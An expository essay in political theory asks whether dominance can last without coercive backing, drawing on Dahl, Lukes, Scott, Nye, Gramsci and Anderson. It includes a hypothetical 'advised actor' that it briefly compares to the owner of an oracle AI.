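# Whether Social and Political Dominance Can Last Without Coercive Backing

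## What would it mean to dominate without coercion?

Political theorists have long disagreed about whether a person, party, company or state can hold a leading position without force behind it. Some get their way through persuasion, reputation, control of the agenda or skill in bargaining, as when a party keeps winning elections or a small state repeatedly negotiates favorable treaties. One school of thought holds that such positions can be as durable as any other, because people who agree do not need to be coerced. Realists, who treat the capacity for force as what ultimately settles conflicts, think these positions last until someone with an army decides to end them.

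Part of the disagreement is about words. "Power", "influence" and "coercion" overlap in ordinary speech, and scholars have defined them differently.

### Power and influence

The usual starting point is the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition in *The Concept of Power* (1957), under which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, even though they all comply, because they would do so anyway. A policeman who sends traffic down a side street does have power over drivers who would otherwise have gone straight.

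Dahl measured power as the difference between two probabilities. Let p1 be the probability that B does something if A acts, and p2 the probability that B does it if A does nothing. The amount of A's power is then M = p1 − p2. In Dahl's example, a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor politely asks him to read it and the chance stays at 1%, M is zero. If the professor threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99%, M is 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. M is negative if A's action makes B less likely to do what A wants, as with a boy who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow the lawn.

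The number means little without what Dahl called the base of the power (the resources A can draw on), the means (how A uses them) and the scope (which of B's actions they affect). The professor's base is his right to fail students, his means is the threat, and his scope is Jones's holiday reading. He may have no influence over how Jones votes. Dahl also saw no valid way to compare powers of different scope. He could make ten students stay in town for a Friday examination, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought it would be arbitrary to say which of them had more power.

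A long run of wins can make someone look more powerful than they are, because winning shows power only when the others would otherwise have refused. Dahl imagined a company president whose officers carry out every new policy at once. The president seems powerful until an investigator learns that the head of sales suggested each policy beforehand. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) describes a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass. Congress enacts them all, but this doesn't show that the president has power over it.

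Power here means the ability to get others to do, accept or want what they otherwise would not. "Accept" and "want" cover two further "faces" of power, keeping matters off the agenda and shaping people's desires. Bachrach and Baratz used "power" more narrowly, for cases where A can threaten a penalty, and called it influence when A changes B's course without any threat. Influence keeps that meaning here, but counts as a form of power. If Jones reads the book because he catches the professor's enthusiasm for it, the professor has influenced him, and M might be the same 0.98.

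### Coercion and force

Coercion is getting compliance by threatening to make refusal worse than compliance, as when a robber says "your money or your life" and the victim hands over the wallet. Force is physical action that removes the choice, as when the robber kills the victim and takes the wallet. Bachrach and Baratz make the same distinction, because a threatened person can still decide what to do. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion*, however, treats both as coercion, calling force "physical" and threats "volitional", and notes that some writers consider imprisonment the clearest case.

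This section separates coercion from force because coercion, like influence, works through the other side's decision, while force works around it. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling described this as the difference between taking what you want and making someone give it to you. A country needs more strength than its opponent to take something, but to make the opponent give it up, it needs to know what the opponent values and fears. Force alone achieves only what requires no cooperation, so an officer who wants to walk a prisoner to jail uses a painful grip to make him move his own legs.

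A threat can easily fail to coerce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of the philosopher Robert Nozick's analysis, in which a threat coerces only if the threatener gets the message across, the target finds it credible, and the target holds back at least partly because of it. Bachrach and Baratz give the example of an armed sentry who shouts "halt". One intruder, a trained soldier, would stop for any sentry, armed or not, so he does not stop because of the gun. Another, a saboteur, runs for the gate anyway, and the sentry uses force, shooting him because the threat has failed.

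It can also be hard to say whether something is a threat at all. Suppose an uncle tells his nephew, "You'll inherit my house if you do as I say." Nozick's test, as Kiener explains it, compares the proposal with a baseline, which may be what people normally expect or what morality requires. The uncle is threatening to take the house away if his nephew had every reason to expect it, but making an offer if it was neither expected nor owed. An actor is in much the same position when it hints that it might stop giving advice its allies have come to depend on. The hint may be coercive or only hard bargaining, but it involves no force either way.

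### Authority, legitimacy and dominance

People in an office may follow a colleague's suggestions because the colleague is clever, but they follow the manager's instructions because she is the manager. The colleague has influence, while the manager has authority, which is a recognised claim to have one's commands obeyed. The sociologist Max Weber (1922) made this distinction in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*. He defined power as the probability that an actor can carry out its will despite resistance, on whatever basis, and authority more narrowly as the probability that a given group will obey a command with a specific content. A big bank that can push smaller banks into a cartel does not yet have authority over them. It would if its managers could issue orders to the other banks and expect compliance whatever the orders were. Weber put superiority through skill in discussion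 in the same class as the bank's market position, as a source of influence but not by itself of authority.

Legitimacy is the belief that a ruler is entitled to obedience. A new manager benefits from it on her first morning, when the staff do as she asks before they know whether she is any good. According to Weber, the belief may rest on law, tradition or devotion to an exceptional person. To govern any considerable number of people, a ruler normally needs a staff that reliably carries out orders, and Weber thought that a staff held together by pay and advantage alone was relatively unstable. A ruler with loyal guards and helpless subjects can drop all pretence of legitimacy towards the subjects, but legitimacy in the eyes of the guards still matters.

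Dominance is a lasting position in which one actor prevails over its rivals on most matters that count. For example, a partner dominates a law firm if she gets her way on fees, hiring and clients for fifteen years, but not if she only wins one argument about fees. Given Dahl's doubts about a common scale, applying "most matters that count" will always take some judgement.

### What can stand behind an actor

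Coercive backing is force that supports an actor's position, whether or not anyone uses it. People who call an actor dominant without such backing may be describing any of four quite different situations.

In the purest cases of dominance without coercion, the actor has no force behind them at all, but such cases are rarer than they look. Weber mentioned the salon, a private gathering whose host could come close to ruling a social world without commanding anyone. The police would still come if someone broke into the host's home. Bargaining, at least inside a state, also has force behind it, since even a brilliant negotiator relies on the courts to enforce contracts. Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that the party who performs first under a contract has no assurance that the other will follow, unless both fear a power that can compel them.

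An actor may instead have force of its own and keep it in reserve, so a peaceful record is weak evidence that it doesn't rely on force. Schelling argued that the power to hurt is most successful when nobody has to use it. He gave the example of Denmark, which came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, even though violence made the Danes submit. Similarly, a kidnapper who returns the victim unhurt after collecting the ransom has still relied on violence.

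Holding office gives a person command of the state's force. In 1951 President Harry Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded American forces in the Pacific and kept publicly attacking the administration's policy. Bachrach and Baratz read the dismissal as an admission of defeat, because neither threats nor authority had brought MacArthur into line. The dismissal still worked because the officers under MacArthur took orders from his successor. An office-holder's force consists of other people's readiness to obey the office. Bachrach and Baratz noted that a famous general may defy the president if he thinks the president lacks the will or the popular support to act.

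Finally, an actor can rely on the force of a protector. In the early 1960s the French president, Charles de Gaulle, pursued a plan for Europe that excluded the Americans and the British while relying on the protection of American nuclear weapons. Washington could not withdraw that protection without disaster for itself as well as for Europe, so the strongest member of the alliance had surprisingly little bargaining power within it. The case is mixed, because France had an army and was building its own nuclear force. It still shows that a protected actor can act very freely without controlling the force that makes its freedom possible, and that it may lose that force if the protector's interests change.

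### The advised actor

An imaginary case helps distinguish these situations. In a country with regular elections, one party wins every vote and secures every treaty it wants because it gets better advice than anyone else. Its advisers can tell which promise will hold a coalition together, which amendment will split the opposition, and what terms a foreign government will accept. The party has no militia or foreign patron. Its main rival keeps losing but has allies in the army.

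The party in this case is the "advised actor." The case is a fair test only if the party's wins are real in Dahl's sense, meaning that parliament passes laws it would have rejected had the party not argued for them. Good advice alone gives the party only influence, but winning the election also gives it office, and with that a claim on the obedience of soldiers and police. On paper, the rival then faces the whole force of the state. The case is hard because whether the rival actually faces any force depends on what the rival's friends in the army do. The party's one great skill is affecting what people decide, and soldiers can arrest someone whatever that person decides, though the soldiers must still decide whether to make the arrest.

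The same question has come up for artificial intelligence. *Thinking inside the box* defines an oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. It can therefore affect the world only through the person who asks, which *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) gives as a reason such systems might be safer than ones that act for themselves. The owner of a very capable oracle would be much like the advised actor, with superb advice on every vote and negotiation but no soldiers supplied with it. People dispute how far restricting an oracle to answering questions limits its owner. A small game in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the owner's advantage. Two players each search one of two places for a treasure. A player who alone picks the right place takes it all, and otherwise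 each gets half. Without advice, each can expect 1/2. If an AI tells only one of them where the treasure is, that player always picks correctly and the other does so half the time, so the informed player averages 3/4. If the AI tells both, each is back at 1/2. The gain in this game comes entirely from having advice that the rival lacks.

### Four stages

"Can the advised actor stay dominant?" is really several questions, and they arise at different times.

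1. Gaining the position. Can better advice take the party to the top while everyone competes by argument, votes and bargains?
2. Keeping it while rivals obey the rules. Will parties that lose every time go on taking part, when the next contest looks no more promising than the last?
3. Surviving the first use of force. If soldiers surround the parliament one morning and arrest the cabinet, does the party still hold office that evening?
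4. Recovering afterwards. If it does not, can its leaders get back from prison or exile, and how long would that take?

A theory can be right about one of these and wrong about another. An account of soft power, Joseph Nye's term for getting what one wants by attraction, might explain the party's rise very well but be no help in explaining the morning of the arrests. Conversely, even if armed men beat unarmed ones in any direct confrontation, that only determines who holds the parliament building by nightfall. Who governs the country five years later also depends on whether people turn up for work, pay taxes and pass on orders, and as Schelling pointed out, force alone cannot produce that kind of cooperation. Threats may produce it, or they may backfire. Bachrach and Baratz cite the German practice of killing civilian hostages in occupied countries during the Second World War, which was meant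 to pacify the population but markedly stiffened its resistance. An actor that loses at the first use of force may therefore have lost for good, for a few years, or hardly at all.

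## How can one actor get its way without threats?

The advised party has no soldiers to send, so it can gain only through other people's decisions. It can influence those decisions through any of the three faces of power: winning open contests, controlling the agenda or shaping what people want. Soft power, the best-known theory of influence between states, is mostly about the last of these.

### Winning open decisions

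In two much-discussed books of the 1950s, the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that a small elite ran American politics, and Floyd Hunter argued that one ran a city of half a million people that he called Regional City. Dahl complained that neither had tested the claim. He argued that to show a ruling elite exists, a researcher needs a well-defined group, a fair sample of important decisions on which that group disagrees with everyone else, and evidence that the group regularly wins.

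Dahl ran a test of this kind in New Haven, Connecticut, and published it as *Who Governs?* (1961). He looked at decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. For each decision, he identified who had proposed the winning option, who had vetoed someone else's proposal, and who had proposed something and lost. He then counted each person's successes and defeats. Mostly, different people succeeded on different issues, so he found no single elite. Elected officials also considered the next election, which gave voters some indirect influence.

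A researcher who applied Dahl's method to the advised party's country would find one group that was the most successful on every issue, whereas Dahl found no such group in New Haven. But this result would cover only contests in which the losers agreed to follow the rules.

### Keeping matters off the agenda

Bachrach and Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that Dahl had studied only the matters that reached a decision. They argued that an actor also has power if it can confine politics to questions that cannot hurt it, which they later called "nondecision-making". The powerful may stifle a demand before anyone voices it, keep it away from the body that could grant it, or let it pass and then undermine it when officials carry it out. They found that the mayor and business leaders in Baltimore kept black residents' grievances from becoming dangerous political issues by making certain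 appointments and setting up task forces on poverty.

The political scientist Matthew Crenson compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally polluted air. East Chicago, where several steel companies operated, acted to clean its air in 1949. Gary, which US Steel had built and still dominated, waited until 1962. Lukes (2005) recounts in *Power* that US Steel hardly ever intervened in Gary's debate. Its executives agreed that the pollution was terrible but did nothing. One campaigner complained that a fight would at least have got somewhere. Crenson then used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that air pollution tended to be less of an issue where industry had a reputation for power. The correlations were modest, mostly between 0.20 and 0.40.

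US Steel threatened nobody, so it did not coerce Gary under the definition used so far. But everyone in Gary knew the company paid the wages, and some people may have kept quiet because they feared for their jobs. The advised party has no payroll of that size, but it could gain a similar reputation by winning. After ten years of defeats, the opposition may stop proposing bills it expects to lose.

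An actor can also disable its opponents by giving them too much to argue about. In a preface to the newest edition of his book, published in Circus Bazaar, Lukes describes how the second Trump administration announced so many measures at once that its opponents could not focus on any of them. He calls this "demobilization through chaos".

Both techniques work only if rivals bring their disputes to the same institutions. A party that controls parliament's timetable can keep a bill from coming to a vote, but it can't stop colonels from discussing the government among themselves.

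### Shaping what people want

Bachrach and Baratz thought that to find hidden power, a researcher had to find a grievance, even if only a private one. If nobody had one, the researcher had to presume that people agreed. Steven Lukes, a political and social theorist, rejected this in the first edition of *Power* in 1974. He argued that the most effective use of power is to stop the grievance from forming. People may accept their position because they can't imagine another, think it natural, or believe that God ordained it.

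A survey from Bengal, which Lukes takes from the economist Amartya Sen, shows that people can fail to notice their own serious deprivation. In 1944, a year after the great famine there, only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 48.5% of widowers, although the widows were significantly worse off in health and nutrition. The survey does not show that anyone set out to keep the women from noticing, or even that the people who benefited had caused it.

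Lukes accepts that a claim about this third face needs both a reason to think that people would otherwise have wanted something else and an account of how the powerful prevented it. For the first, he suggests watching what people do when the pressure eases, an idea he draws from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci. His examples are the reactions of Czechs when communist controls loosened in 1968 and the mass conversion of Indian Untouchables to Buddhism in 1956, which suggests that they had never simply agreed with the caste system.

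The philosopher Daniel Little complains in *Lukes on power* that Lukes says very little in his book about what enables one group to wield such influence over another. Lukes does discuss possible mechanisms in the 2005 edition, including the upbringing of Victorian women and the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea that people absorb their social position into the way they walk and talk. But he wonders whether Bourdieu's idea is more than a suggestive metaphor.

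In the same edition, Lukes corrects his 1974 definition of exercising power as affecting other people against their interests. He came to think this was a mistake because power is a capacity that its holder may never use, and because an actor can be powerful by serving other people's interests. A party whose advice leaves everybody better off may therefore be very powerful.

An actor can get its way by having the best arguments. Lukes is undecided about whether such rational persuasion is power. It gets people to think what they otherwise would not have thought, but they accept the reasons for themselves, so it seems odd to credit the persuader with the result. It does count as power under the definition adopted earlier, but it is probably less secure than power based on beliefs absorbed in childhood, since someone persuaded by a good argument may change their mind again when they hear a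 better one.

### A valley in Appalachia

The best-known attempt to observe the third face is *Power and Powerlessness* (Gaventa 1982), a study of the Clear Fork Valley in central Appalachia. John Gaventa, a political sociologist, wanted to know why people in this poor mining valley put up with extreme inequality. A British-owned company had bought much of the land in the late nineteenth century. Gaventa traced the valley's history from the company's arrival, through the rise and defeat of a union movement between 1929 and 1933, to local elections and attempts to reform the miners' union decades later.

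He argued that the three faces build on one another. People who lose open fights learn not to start them, and after a generation or two they may no longer see anything to fight about. Because he had a long record of one place, he could check whether people began to resist when the company or the union bosses lost some of their control. This comes closer to testing his explanation than a one-time survey of attitudes would.

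The valley is weak evidence for dominance without coercion, though, because the miners' apparent resignation came after the company and the state had put down their rebellion. Returning to the subject almost forty years later, Gaventa (2019), in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, stressed how much resistance there had always been in the region and how much remained.

### Real interests and pretended agreement

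Many critics thought Lukes had given himself an unfair advantage. The political scientist Nelson Polsby argued that if an observer can decide what a group's "real interests" are, the observer can dismiss any disagreement from the group as false consciousness, so no evidence could ever count against the theory. Raymond Wolfinger made a related point about theories that predict people in a certain position will rebel. If those people don't rebel, either someone used power to stop them or the theory is wrong, and Wolfinger saw no way to tell which.

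Lukes first replied that people, not the observer, identify their own interests, and that they do so when they choose with some independence from whoever has power over them, for instance by taking part in democratic politics. He later cited women's groups in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, whose members quickly stopped valuing traditions of deference that had once seemed good to them. Another critic, Ted Benton, asked how anyone could know when people were free enough from that power for their choice to count, or whether somebody else was now influencing it. The organisers of a women's group, for example, could influence what its members come to value.

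By 2005 Lukes no longer thought that there was one correct list of anyone's real interests, and said that what counts as real depends on what the researcher is trying to explain. He now used "false consciousness" to mean only the result of a power to mislead, which is never more than partly effective. In Democracy in Question?'s interview *When and how is power visible in politics?* (2021), he answered the charge that he was patronising by asking whether his critics really believe that nobody is ever misled. That is a fair question, but it does not help anyone distinguish people who are misled from people who just disagree with Lukes.

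Whether people mean what they say matters more to how long an actor's dominance will last than the dispute about interests does, though that dispute matters a great deal for judging whether the dominance is fair. The anthropologist James Scott argued in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) that dominated people often say things they do not mean.

Scott studied slavery, serfdom, untouchability, colonial rule and prison camps. People in these settings bowed, flattered and agreed in front of their masters, a performance he called the public transcript. The hidden transcript was what they said in the slave quarters, in taverns and at secret religious meetings. It also appeared in public, disguised in rumours, songs and jokes. Scott rejected both the "thick" claim that rulers persuade the ruled that the system is just and the "thin" claim that rulers persuade them it is inevitable. Slaves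 and peasants rebelled quite often and almost always lost, so if they misjudged their chances, they overestimated them.

Lukes answered Scott in three ways. First, Scott's cases come from openly brutal systems, where people gain the most by pretending. Second, Scott treats obedience as a tactic, as a rule, unless there is strong reason not to, which assumes what he needs to prove. Third, one person can pretend about some things while sincerely accepting others. Scott conceded that Gaventa's valley supported both the thick and the thin version.

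Scott expected sincere acceptance to be rarest under heavy coercion. A slave who obeys to avoid a whipping needs no other reason, so he doesn't have to persuade himself that slavery is right. If that is correct, a party that threatens nobody should have more sincere supporters than a slaveholder has. But Scott thought that large rewards have the same effect as heavy coercion. A party that has been in office for fifteen years has handed out many jobs and contracts, and the people who hold them have good reason to applaud the party regardless of what they privately think of it.

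A regime can also last a long time on pretence. Lukes recalled in the interview for *Democracy in Question?* that in the later decades of communism in Eastern Europe, it was hard to find anyone who believed in the system, but everybody knew how to behave. Those regimes had police and a Soviet garrison behind them. An actor without such backing that mistakes public shows of support for belief will discover its mistake when it most needs real support.

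### Attraction between states

The political scientist Joseph Nye introduced the idea of soft power in *Bound to Lead* (1990). Soft power works through attraction, while hard power works through threats and payments. He argued that a country's attraction comes from its culture when others like it, its political values when it lives up to them, and its foreign policies when others see them as legitimate.

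Attraction is supposed to change policy in two ways. Sometimes a foreign leader admires a country and wants to follow its example. More often, the public's like or dislike of the country makes it easier or harder for the leader to cooperate with it. In 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil, and Nye attributed such refusals partly to how unpopular the United States had become. He also admitted that governments find soft power hard to use, because foreign ministries do not control film studios and universities, and results can take years.

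Nye never claimed that attraction could replace force. In *Think Again: Soft Power* (2006), he remarked that the North Korean leader Kim Jong Il's love of Hollywood films was unlikely to affect his decisions about nuclear weapons. He also noted that soft power had failed to persuade the Taliban to stop supporting al-Qaeda in the 1990s, and that it took an invasion to end that support. Nye accepted that military strength and wealth can be attractive, but he denied that soft power always depends on them. Realists disagree with him because they think that admiration follows strength.

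Attraction is difficult to measure. Brand Finance's 2026 soft power index ranks the United States first and South Korea outside the top ten, while an International Monetary Fund index for 2021 ranked South Korea first. These indexes add up things that might attract people, such as culture and education. They don't measure whether anybody acts differently as a result, which researchers have tested in two quite different ways.

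In *In Search of Soft Power* (2012), Benjamin Goldsmith and Yusaku Horiuchi used opinion surveys from 58 countries to test whether a public's view of American foreign policy helped to predict its government's cooperation with Washington in 2003. Opinion had a large effect on whether countries committed troops to the war in Iraq, even after they controlled for several kinds of hard power. It had only small effects on policy towards the International Criminal Court and on votes in the United Nations General Assembly. They concluded that attraction counts when the public cares about the issue. However, the study covers a single year, and governments' decisions may have partly shaped opinion, because a government that has decided to join a war usually tries to win its voters over.

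*Foreign Aid and Soft Power* (2022), by Robert Blair, Robert Marty and Philip Roessler, deals with that problem better but measures only public opinion. Using surveys and aid records from 38 African countries, the researchers compared the views of people living near aid projects that had already started with those of people living near the sites of later ones. American aid seemed to increase support for the United States and for elections. Chinese aid did not increase support for China and may have reduced it, and it seemed to increase support for Britain, France and other former colonial powers. Aid can clearly fail to win public support for the donor. The study does not show whether American aid led governments to do more of what Washington wanted.

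Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that attraction sometimes affects policy. They cover elected and unelected governments making ordinary foreign-policy choices. But the attractive country in each study did not have to rely on attraction alone; the United States, for example, had the world's strongest army in 2003.

Shortly after Nye's death in May 2025, *Foreign Affairs* published his last assessment, *The End of the Long American Century*, written with his long-time collaborator Robert Keohane. They argued that President Trump's reliance on coercion was using up the trust and attraction on which much American influence rested. They accepted that hard power usually wins in the short run, but held that soft power often prevails in the long run. This gives the United States a reason to be patient, but the advised party may be unable to wait that long because its leaders could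 be in prison by then.

### Can words coerce?

Nye's distinction depends on attraction being different from threats. Janice Bially Mattern, a scholar of international relations, challenged this in *Why 'Soft Power' Isn't So Soft* (2005). In her view, countries become attractive through argument about what is real and who belongs where, rather than by nature. One side can win that argument through what she called representational force, which means telling a story in which the listener can refuse only by giving up part of its own identity.

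Her main example is President George W. Bush's statement, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, that countries were either with the United States or with the terrorists. Bush was treating any government that stayed out of his campaign as siding with the terrorists, even if it had good reasons to stay out. A government that thought of itself as civilised and peaceful could hardly accept that description. Other governments then joined, and from outside this could look like attraction to the American cause.

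In the terms used so far, this is coercion rather than force, because the listener can still refuse and accept the consequences. Mattern's argument implies that even an unarmed actor can coerce. The advised party's advisers can make refusal painful without police if they know exactly which accusation a rival cannot bear. The argument also implies that some of the party's apparent admirers may resent it. The method works only on people who care about the identity under threat. A general who sees himself as a defender of the constitution may shrink from being called a traitor to it, but one who thinks the party betrayed the country years ago will take the accusation as proof that he is right.

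### Reaching the people with weapons

Suppose the advised party wins its votes, its opponents no longer raise the issues that would hurt it, and nine voters in ten sincerely like it. The remaining voters may have little effect on the next election, but if one of them commands the garrison in the capital, that person could still remove the party from power, because a few battalions can arrest a cabinet without anyone else's agreement.

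Public popularity may still help if soldiers come from the same families as voters and read the same newspapers. But armies often recruit from particular regions or classes, train people apart from civilian life and reward loyalty to the unit. An adviser who knows how to win over suburban parents may not know how to win over captains. Winning votes in parliament or controlling its timetable also doesn't constrain an officer who has decided to ignore parliament.

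Of the three faces, only shaping wants could stop such an officer before he gives the order. It would have to change the wants of the right few thousand people early enough, because wants change slowly and a conspiracy may need only months. The party would also have trouble knowing whether it had succeeded, since officers salute whatever they think of the government and plotters have more reason than most to hide their views. In his preface in Circus Bazaar, Lukes allows that domination that normally stays in the background may work only if its holder occasionally uses coercion, or force where coercion fails. The advised party could use either only through officers like these.

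## Does hegemony rest on consent or on force held in reserve?

Hegemony is leadership that the led largely accept. Russian Marxists used the word for the role they wanted workers to play in an alliance with peasants. Its modern meaning comes from Antonio Gramsci (1891–1937), a leader of the Italian Communist Party, who asked how a ruling class gets the people it rules to go along with it.

Gramsci knew from experience how little protection votes can give. He won a seat in the Italian parliament in 1924, which made him immune from prosecution, but Mussolini's police arrested him in November 1926. A special tribunal sentenced him to more than twenty years in prison, and the prosecutor said the state had to stop his brain from working for that long. Gramsci filled about three thousand pages of notebooks in prison and died a few days after his shortened sentence ended.

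### How Gramsci thought consent was organised

Gramsci wanted to know why workers in Western Europe had not followed the Russians into revolution. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci* explains, he thought Western ruling classes had built up consent among much of the population through schools, churches, newspapers and private associations, and no longer governed mainly through the army, the police and the courts.

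Intellectuals did this work. Gramsci used the term for anyone whose job involves explaining things to non-specialists, including priests, managers, engineers and civil servants. They influenced what he called common sense, the mixture of religion, folklore and received opinion that people live by. If a priest convinces a farm labourer that poverty is God's will, the landlord has less need of the police. Gramsci's account describes Lukes's third face of power and also identifies who shapes people's beliefs.

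The Nation's *Perry Anderson's Long Goodbye* also stresses that nobody can lead by consent without conceding something to the led. Gramsci thought one could judge how far a class had extended its leadership partly by how much of its immediate interest it had given up. For example, factory owners who accept a shorter working day lose some profit, but their workers may no longer want to take over the factory.

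Gramsci compared the struggle for power in the West to trench warfare, in notes that New Left Review quoted at length in 1976. In the First World War, a bombardment sometimes seemed to have destroyed the enemy's defences when it had broken only the outer line, and the advancing troops then met a second line that still held. He thought an economic slump in the West might similarly shake the government but leave the schools, churches and newspapers behind it intact. Russia in 1917 had few such institutions behind the state, so revolutionaries could seize power in one assault. Western revolutionaries would have to win people over, institution by institution, before they took office.

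Gramsci still expected rulers to turn to force in moments of crisis, when people no longer consented of their own accord. In one note he described the state as "hegemony protected by the armour of coercion", which treats hegemony as consent and coercion as something separate from it. In other notes he described hegemony itself as a combination of force and consent, and his readers have disagreed ever since about which he meant.

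### Force that decides in a crisis

In *The Antinomies of Antonio Gramsci* (2017), a lightly revised edition of his 1976 essay, the historian Perry Anderson found three incompatible accounts of hegemony in Gramsci's prison notebooks. Sometimes Gramsci located hegemony in private institutions and the use of force in the state. Sometimes he attributed both hegemony and force to each. Sometimes he treated state and society as the same thing, which makes it hard to say how a democracy differs from a fascist dictatorship that has taken over the unions and newspapers.

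Anderson proposed that both the state and private institutions produce consent, but only the state may lawfully use force. He also thought Gramsci had overlooked parliament, the most important source of consent in the West. People who elect their rulers tend to believe that they govern themselves, and so that there is no ruling class.

If that is right, belief in elections protects the advised party better than belief in the party itself. Its voters and many of its opponents accept its government because it won an election, so it would have defenders well beyond its own supporters if soldiers moved against it. But they would accept the rival just as readily if the rival won, and they may stop accepting any government if they come to think that only one party can ever win.

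Anderson wrote that power in Western democracies was "dominated by culture and determined by coercion". On an ordinary day, almost all obedience comes from belief, and the army stays in its barracks. But the army's existence makes opponents rule out things they could otherwise try, and without it the system of persuasion would become fragile. In a revolutionary crisis, the government would have to fall back on its soldiers, which he called a law of capitalism.

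One of his examples was Italy, where fascist squads attacked workers and burned down union offices across the north between 1920 and 1922. The squads looked like a private army, but they could act freely only because the police and the army tacitly covered for them. The socialists' success in the 1919 election did not protect their buildings. But the left was also divided, so force may not have been the only reason it lost.

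The supposed law is hard to test. Few rich democracies have faced a revolution since the Second World War, and if one came through a crisis without using soldiers, Anderson could reply that capitalism had never been in danger. He accepted that only a historical comparison of actual political systems could settle the matter. His claim also concerns attempts to end capitalism. A rival who wants only to replace the advised party would not threaten the whole economic order, so there might be no general move by either side to call out the army.

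### Is consent needed at all?

Anderson thinks that hegemony depends mostly on consent from day to day. The German sociologist Wolfgang Streeck (2017) went further in *You need a gun*, a review of Anderson for the London Review of Books. He claimed that hegemony has never lasted without coercion but has more often than not managed without consent. In his view, a leading power doesn't always have to carry guns, but it needs a good supply of them. He argued, against Weber, that a regime's stability comes from its ability to replace legitimacy with coercion when legitimacy runs out, rather than from legitimacy itself.

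Streeck tested the claim on Germany's position in the European Union. The German public does not tolerate casualties, and German troops abroad have done little fighting, mostly under American direction. Germany's influence comes from its economic strength and from what it presents as European values. It could also threaten to stop EU subsidies to countries such as Hungary and Poland, which this report counts as coercion without force. In 2017 Streeck did not consider this hegemony. France and Italy had not remade their economies on the German model, Germany could not make them do so, and nobody knew how to end the deadlock.

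Germany's experience is reasonable evidence that money and moral authority together may not be enough for dominance, but weaker evidence that military force was what Germany lacked. Streeck himself called a German invasion of France or Italy unimaginable, so a larger army would probably not have changed French labour law.

Streeck's claim about all of history has a similar weakness. Almost every government has had armed men at its disposal, so their presence in every lasting hegemony does not show that they kept it in place. To show that, he would need to compare these governments with similar ones that lost their armed men. And if he refuses to call any unarmed leader a hegemon, no case could count against his claim.

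### Readings that put consent first

In the 1970s the Italian Communist Party used Gramsci to support the opposite view. It won over a third of the vote in 1976 and hoped to reach socialism through parliament by persuading enough people. In *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* (1985), the political theorists Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe described hegemony as the forming of a shared identity out of many separate struggles, with no class entitled to lead them. Both approaches make persuasion the central task, but neither covers what a movement should do if it fails to persuade the generals. The Italian communists never faced that situation, because they backed a government led by their Christian Democrat opponents. According to Anderson, they got nothing in return, and they lost votes at the next election.

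Pass (2019), in *A (Liberal) Sheep in (Marxist) Wolf's Clothing*, argued that readings like these turn Gramsci into a liberal. He said Gramsci thought rulers used coercion on society as a whole, including their own allies, whenever spontaneous consent faded. State force also supported ordinary economic life, which depends on the enforcement of contracts and the protection of property. But Pass also rejected Anderson's reading because it separated consent and coercion too neatly. Following the Gramsci scholar Peter Thomas, he treated government and private institutions as parts of a single "integral state", distinguishable in analysis but not in practice. Anderson had already replied to Thomas and others in 2017 that they were forcing consistency on unfinished notes that Gramsci knew he might have to correct.

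Gramsci's expectations of a revolution are less in doubt. Athos Lisa, a fellow prisoner, reported in 1933 that Gramsci thought the workers' party would need a military-type organisation to take power. So he did not believe a class could win and keep power by consent alone, although he may have been wrong.

Some obedience is neither consent nor a response to armed force. Marx wrote of the "dull compulsion of economic relations", meaning that people turn up for work because they have to eat. Anderson agreed that this pressure fits neither category. It would help the advised party while the party governs, since civil servants who need their salaries will carry out its policies whether they like them or not. But they would have the same reason to obey whoever took power in a coup.

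### What evidence would separate the readings

All sides of this dispute expect calm streets and soldiers in their barracks in quiet times, so those periods don't help decide between them. The useful cases are those in which either belief or the available force changes while the other stays the same.

When people stop believing in a government but its police and army remain loyal, the government should soon lose control if it depends mainly on consent and survive, perhaps for decades, if it depends mainly on force. Communist Eastern Europe, where Lukes recalled few believers, comes close to this case. Its regimes lasted until 1989, by which time Moscow had made clear that it would no longer send troops to save them. This is fairly strong evidence that governments that begin with little consent depend mainly on force.

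It says much less about popular governments. Testing those would require cases in which a leader stays as popular as before but loses the army, or a protector withdraws. Challengers should then fail if consent is enough, but appear quickly and win if force decides. Researchers would also need private letters, secret ballots or later interviews to tell real support from the pretended kind that Scott described.

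Gramsci's comparison with trenches can also be tested. If two governments have equally loyal armies and suffer equally bad slumps, the one backed by stronger schools, churches and associations should come through better. If they do equally well, those institutions matter less than he thought.

### Banknotes and gold

Anderson compared consent to banknotes and force to gold. Under the gold standard, people paid each other in notes and rarely saw the gold, but the notes kept their value because banks held gold. When confidence failed, people rushed to exchange their notes for gold.

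*Money and Power* (1971), by the political scientist David Baldwin, explains that the sociologist Talcott Parsons and the political scientist Karl Deutsch had made a similar comparison between power and money in the 1960s. They thought power circulates in politics as money does in trade. In their view, people accept an official's order as they accept a banknote, without asking what backs it. Governments keep force in reserve and use it in a showdown to restore confidence in their power, as they might once have used gold to restore confidence in their currency.

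Parsons added a comparison with banking. Voters and party members deposit their support with political leaders, who use it to take on more commitments than they could meet all at once, as banks do with money. In Baldwin's example, banks must keep 20% of deposits in reserve. A first deposit of $10 million can then grow into $50 million of deposits and $40 million of loans if borrowers keep putting the money back into the banks. If depositors ask for more than a fifth of their money at once, the banks cannot pay.

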